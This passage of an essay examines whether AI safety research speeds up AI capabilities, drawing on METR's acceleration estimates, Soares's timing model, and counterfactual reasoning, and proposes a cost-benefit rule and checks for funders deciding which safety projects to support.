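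Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. These models therefore seem to have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, got a similar result when it asked AI agents to investigate questions from human papers that were not yet public. The human authors graded the agents' papers and rejected them, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). CRUX's tests covered only a few research questions, and Epoch AI's covered a single invention. Both are still evidence against the idea that AI is about to take over all capability research while safety research lags behind.

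### Why progress has sped up

AI may already be speeding up capability research a great deal without doing all of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

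The finding surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and it may simply have got the same benefit later. METR's researchers saw data that outsiders have not, which is a reason to give their estimate more weight, but outsiders can't check how they ruled out this explanation.

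A second METR analysis in November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examined pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It used OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicted unseen text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

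AI researchers could have caused the sudden change, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This fits the figures fairly well, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change may be a flaw in the measurement. Two broader measures of capability don't show it, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

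Pretraining loss would be a bad way to look for the side effects of safety research. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Human feedback and rewards for correct reasoning also come after pretraining, so loss would miss their effects.

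If METR can't confidently estimate how much of the acceleration comes from AI assistance, researchers can't expect to find the much smaller contribution of one safety method in the same trends.

### An experiment that would measure the side effect

To measure a capability externality properly, researchers would have to randomly choose who gets a safety result, much as the NIH cut-offs partly left grants to chance. They could recruit teams and give each the same starting model, time and computing power. A randomly chosen half would also get an unpublished safety method, and the other half an unrelated paper. All the teams would try to make the model as capable as possible. Other researchers, who didn't know which teams had the method, would then measure capability and safety with tests the teams had never seen.

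The externality is the average difference in capability between the two groups. Dividing it by the normal rate of progress converts it to time. If a capability index usually rises by 12 points a year and the teams with the method finish one point ahead, the method puts a developer who doesn't already have something similar about a month ahead.

Detecting small effects would take many teams. If final scores typically vary by 2.5 points between teams, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 100 teams in each group. That is impractical with human researchers but possible with AI agents. At 3,000 chip-hours per team, as in Epoch AI's test, and an assumed $2 per chip-hour, computing for 200 teams would cost $1.2 million. Short training runs like those of Chen and colleagues would cost far less, though a benefit in a small model might disappear in a large one.

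In experiments with people, it can also be hard to withhold a tool or a research result from the control group. METR ran randomised trials of how much AI helps software developers, but concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the method had become unreliable. People who are used to a tool may refuse to work without it, and researchers who lack a safety result may hear about it from colleagues. An AI company could partly avoid these problems by giving a new result to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest. It would have too few teams to detect a small effect, but it might detect a large one.

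The experiment would measure only the effect of knowing a result, not the effects of safety-minded money and staff, which were probably larger. It could also miss some uses of the result if the teams consisted of AI agents. Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO even when given the paper, so AI teams might fail to exploit a safety method that human engineers would quickly use to build a more capable model.

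## Choosing AI safety research when its side effects are uncertain

No randomized experiment has measured how much a safety result speeds up capabilities work, so funders have to decide with much weaker evidence, and people in the field give them conflicting advice. Some would avoid any safety work that makes AI much more capable. Others think the side effects are too small to justify giving up useful research. Still others want to speed up certain capabilities on purpose because those capabilities would help with safety. Some also worry that safety research can do harm without making AI more capable, by making a risky system easier to release.

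### Avoiding work that brings powerful AI closer

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the clearest argument for avoiding safety research that also makes AI more capable. Soares thinks that some safety problems take many years however many people work on them, and that little time will remain once companies can build powerful AI. Research that brings that point closer leaves less time for these problems, and hiring more researchers can't make up for the lost years.

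Soares rejects the common defence that a project helps safety more than it helps capability, and he illustrates why with a simplified model. In the model, making AI safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. Many people can divide 900 of these among themselves, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. Suppose powerful AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 shared years but brings AI forward by two years. The project has done more harm than good, because the remaining 24 years are too short to solve the 25-year problems.

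The conclusion depends heavily on the 25-year figure. If the long problems took only 15 years, losing two years would do no harm and completing the shared work would be a large gain. Some readers of the note doubted that such long problems are essential, because engineers may be able to make each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next without a complete theory. Another reader asked whether capability research has slow steps of its own. If it does, safety research that speeds up only the other steps would hardly change when powerful AI arrives.

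Soares favours some theoretical work even though it might advance capability, as long as researchers avoid publishing the results most likely to bring AI closer.

### Accepting small side effects

One argument for accepting the side effects of AI safety research is that the field is small. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that research on AI misuse and misalignment accounts for about 2 per cent of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter was more than 1,000 times that.

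Suppose, as a rough calculation, that one AI researcher in ten worked on safety and none of these safety researchers worried about side effects. Adding the same number of people to capability research might speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because they would compete for the same ideas and computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to increase capability, so their effect might be less than 1 per cent. Over a decade, all of them together would then speed up capability research by at most about five weeks. A single project would account for a small fraction of that, so giving up a promising one to avoid the side effect wouldn't be worthwhile.

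But the calculation describes an average project, and a few projects may account for most of the effect. Human feedback alone may have brought powerful AI forward by weeks or months. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes a related criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). Safety researchers have often assumed that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would limit progress whatever they did. Ngo points out that people in the same community also found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and eventually the supply of chips, and each of them could honestly believe that some other limit would hold.

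Some researchers also argued that faster progress now would leave fewer easy improvements for later, making later progress more gradual. Ngo thinks the opposite is usually true, because earlier work lets people do more later. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, and anyone claiming an exception should have to identify what would limit later progress and explain why that limit will last.

### Speeding up the capabilities that help safety

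IFP expects AI to advance fastest in fields where data is plentiful and people can check answers quickly. It thinks funders can change which fields advance first by supplying data or paying for neglected applications. In cybersecurity, for example, an AI that finds flaws can help attackers or defenders, so it matters whether defenders have working tools first. IFP also wants restrictions on some biological research where defences would take too long to deploy.

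Some safety researchers want to apply this idea to AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have suggested improving AI systems' skills used in safety research, including reasoning about questions with no agreed answer. The systems could then take over some of the research while still weak enough to be fairly safe.

However, capability researchers need many of the same skills. Asking a model to reason step by step began as an easy way to get better answers and later inspired new training methods. Ngo thinks if researchers had been trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they could easily have invented reasoning models.

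The risk probably depends on what the funder pays for. A general training method can spread to other uses quickly. Data on a narrow subject should have less effect elsewhere. For example, recordings of a rare language could make a model much better at that language but hardly better at programming. A funder who wants AI to be better at moral philosophy could therefore pay philosophers to write and grade arguments, which seems safer than paying for a new way to train models on vague questions. Safety researchers would still need a way to tell whether they could trust the model's work.

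### Making risky systems easier to release

A company will usually release an AI system once it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Because the company would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, it may accept more risk than the public would. Safety research often fixes the visible faults first, which could lead a company to release a system that is still dangerous in less obvious ways.

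Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if released, and the company will release it only if it believes the risk is below 3 per cent. Safety researchers fix the visible faults, which lowers the true risk from 10 to 5 per cent and the company's estimate of it from 8 to 2 per cent. The company now releases the system, so the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent. But if the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have cut the chance from 10 to 5 per cent.

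Competition makes it likely that companies would release many systems anyway, although Google held back its LaMDA chatbot. The argument is also weaker if failures vary in severity, because then each improvement prevents some harm. Taken to its limit, it would count against almost any safety research, including research that worked. It's most useful as a reason to prefer tests that could show a system isn't ready over methods that only hide its faults.

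### Whether anyone can tell safe technologies from risky ones

Choosing between technologies is harder if nobody can reliably say which ones reduce risk. Nielsen worries that funders increasingly act as if they could, and he gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree:

- The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack deters an enemy, but it also lets a country destroy one.
- A missile shield protects a country, but might also make it more willing to attack first.
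- Brain-computer interfaces could help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments influence their thoughts.
- Geoengineering could limit climate change, or disrupt the Indian monsoon.
- Vaccines save lives, but an attacker could immunise its own side before spreading a disease.

Opinions about which technologies to promote can also change completely. When Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it might help protect people from nanotechnology. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote of useful and harmful technologies in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". *My simple model for alignment vs capability* treats alignment research as effectively part of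 capability research, since its end product would also be a powerful AI.

In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues argue only that such judgements are sometimes possible, a more modest claim than the one Nielsen attacks. An earlier version adds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when people know much more about its effects. Sandberg expects judgements to be most reliable when a safety technology acts directly on the problem, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies.

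By Sandberg's standard, AI as a whole is very hard to classify, but a single test or training method is easier. Nielsen's objection is therefore a good reason not to label a whole field permanently, but a weaker reason not to judge individual projects. He suggests reviewing such judgements regularly and getting them from several independent people. Both would take a funder little time or money.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

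The history partly supports the claim that someone else would have done the work. Separate groups developed public-key encryption, the integrated circuit and reasoning models within a few years of each other, so stopping one group would not have prevented the technology.

The claim that the work would have happened anyway is less convincing when large amounts of money are involved. Government orders for the first chips, and later gamers' purchases of graphics cards, probably each brought progress forward by several years, even though the basic ideas already existed. A funder is more likely to make a difference by paying for production on a scale nobody else would attempt than by paying for an idea that several groups are close to.

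It also matters whether the other groups are independent. Ngo checked the claim against the history of the leading AI companies and found that the "someone else" was often another safety researcher making the same argument. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and pressed the company to take language models more seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Google's LaMDA shows there was at least one other route to a chatbot, so Ngo's evidence weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

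A simple model shows how much the independence of research groups matters. Suppose a typical group would take an average of 24 months to make a discovery, with the same chance of success every month. With six independent groups, the first success would come after four months on average. If the groups share so many staff and ideas that they amount to only two, the average wait is 12 months. Funding a project that succeeds immediately would then bring the discovery forward by an average of 12 months instead of four.

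### A rule for weighing benefit against harm

A funder can combine these estimates by funding a project only if:

safety benefit > probability of the coupling × months of counterfactual acceleration × harm per month

The safety benefit is what the project adds beyond what others would have achieved, minus any harm from making risky systems easier to release. The probability of the coupling is the chance that developers use the result to make AI more capable. The months are how much earlier, on average, powerful AI would then arrive, and the harm per month is the harm from losing one month of preparation. The benefit and the harm must be measured in the same unit, which in the example below is chances in a million of a global catastrophe.

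The harm from losing a month is difficult to estimate. One reader of Soares's note guessed that doubling the time between people understanding roughly how to build AI with human-level abilities and AI becoming far more capable than people would be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. If that period is four years, losing a month removes log₂(48 ÷ 47), or about 3 per cent, of a doubling. If a lost share of the future's value is treated as an equal chance of catastrophe, the lost month adds a risk of about 150 to 300 in a million. If the period is only one year, the added risk is about 630 to 1,260 in a million.

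This table is illustrative, and all its numbers except the 200 are invented. Project A develops a test that detects when a model is lying. Project B develops a way for people to train models that know more than their trainers do.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit (chances in a million) | 30 | 100 |
| Probability of the coupling | 5% | 60% |
| Months of counterfactual acceleration | 0.5 | 1 |
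| Harm per month (chances in a million) | 200 | 200 |
| Expected harm (chances in a million) | 5 | 120 |
| Decision | Fund | Do not fund |

The decision on Project B depends mainly on how much it would accelerate powerful AI, because that estimate has the widest plausible range. Estimates for human feedback ran from a few days to a few months. If Project B brought powerful AI forward by three days, its expected harm would be 12 and the funder should support it. At two months, the expected harm would be 240. The funder should support Project B only if the acceleration is less than 25 days, and nobody can currently measure a difference of that size. Project A is a much safer choice, since its acceleration or its probability of coupling would have to be six times as large to change the decision.

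Unlikely but large effects count too. A 1 per cent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by five years gives an expected loss of 0.6 months, the same as Project B's. Soares makes a similar point about unusual theoretical research, which is less likely to speed up AI but could speed it up a lot.

The rule also treats every month as equally valuable. In Soares's model, however, losing the first year does no harm because 25 years still remain, while losing any more time is fatal. A funder who doesn't know how long the safety problems will take to solve, or when powerful AI will arrive, can't tell which month is critical, so a constant harm per month is a reasonable approximation for small changes in timing.

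Delay also does harm. IFP cites an estimate that a group of achievable medical technologies, including better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, would together save about 3.6 million lives a year, or 300,000 a month. By comparison, a 200-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 1.6 million expected deaths. If faster AI delivered all those technologies a month sooner, which is a very generous assumption, the net harm per month would fall by about a fifth, just enough to make Project B worth funding. On that assumption, faster progress would be a net benefit if losing a month raised the catastrophic risk by less than about 38 in a million.

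A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that such reasoning is vague enough to support any conclusion, and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good. This is a serious problem for the rule, because a small change to one guess can reverse the answer. Someone with no stake in the project should make the guesses, preferably before seeing the result.

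### Checks a funder can make

A funder can begin by asking whether a team trying to build more powerful AI would use the project's results, hire its staff or sell to the same customers. Every link between technologies in the case histories involved shared tools, talent or markets, so this check is a well-supported way to find possible links. It is much worse at predicting which links will cause harm. Dozens of countries had civil nuclear programmes that could have helped them build a bomb, and most never tried. Almost all AI projects use similar chips, software and skills, so the funder needs to identify a particular method, group of people or kind of customer that the two would share.

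The next step is to look for a warning from a specialist that has a known date. In six of the seven cases where the harm or the risky technology arrived, someone had described the danger beforehand. This is fairly strong evidence for taking detailed warnings seriously, but the predicted timing was often wrong, and nobody knows how many similar warnings were false alarms. A warning should therefore lead the funder to look more closely at the research, not to refuse it automatically. If there is no warning, the funder could pay an engineer who works on AI capabilities to write a page on how they would use the result. Ngo recommends also stating in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and admitting it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

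When there are many independent funders, refusing a project will probably delay the risky technology less. The historical support for this is mixed. Private and state money kept embryo research going after a federal funding ban, while USAID could end its own virus-hunting programme before field work began. Having many funders also makes a harmful project more likely to find support, a problem that Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one will approve it is 65 per cent. A funder should therefore find out whether others have already turned the project down, and why.

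Finally, the funder should ask whether the researchers could delay the result or share it with only some developers. The evidence that this works is limited. Sandberg reports that American secrecy orders on patents seem to have kept inventions out of public use and reduced later work based on them, even after the orders were lifted. But GCHQ's secrecy about encryption gained only a few years, and Soviet censors failed to see the value of Ufimtsev's radar research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model but withheld the largest version. Two Brown University researchers released their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

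Withholding a safety result also prevents other developers from using the method and outsiders from looking for its faults. Sharing it privately makes the most sense when a few leading companies could obtain most of the safety benefit, and less sense for a test that independent inspectors need to use.

### What laboratories and funders do now

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI better at all kinds of tasks because it did not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, largely for competitive reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the methods behind their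 2026 encryption findings.

In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default. Two years later it said that this research had largely failed, so its experience shows little about whether secrecy works.

Policies that restrict capability research but encourage the publication of safety research do little to prevent safety research from advancing capabilities. OpenAI published its work on human feedback, and Anthropic published its study of induction heads. A company would also have to review its safety papers for this side effect.

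Funders have said less in public about how they weigh these effects. IFP has published a list of projects meant to speed up useful and defensive technologies, and is looking for people to build them. American funding for biology now comes with an annual reporting rule. A funder of AI safety could set a simpler condition, requiring researchers to agree before they start on who will check the results for side effects, how long that person can delay publication, and which developers can see the results in the meantime.
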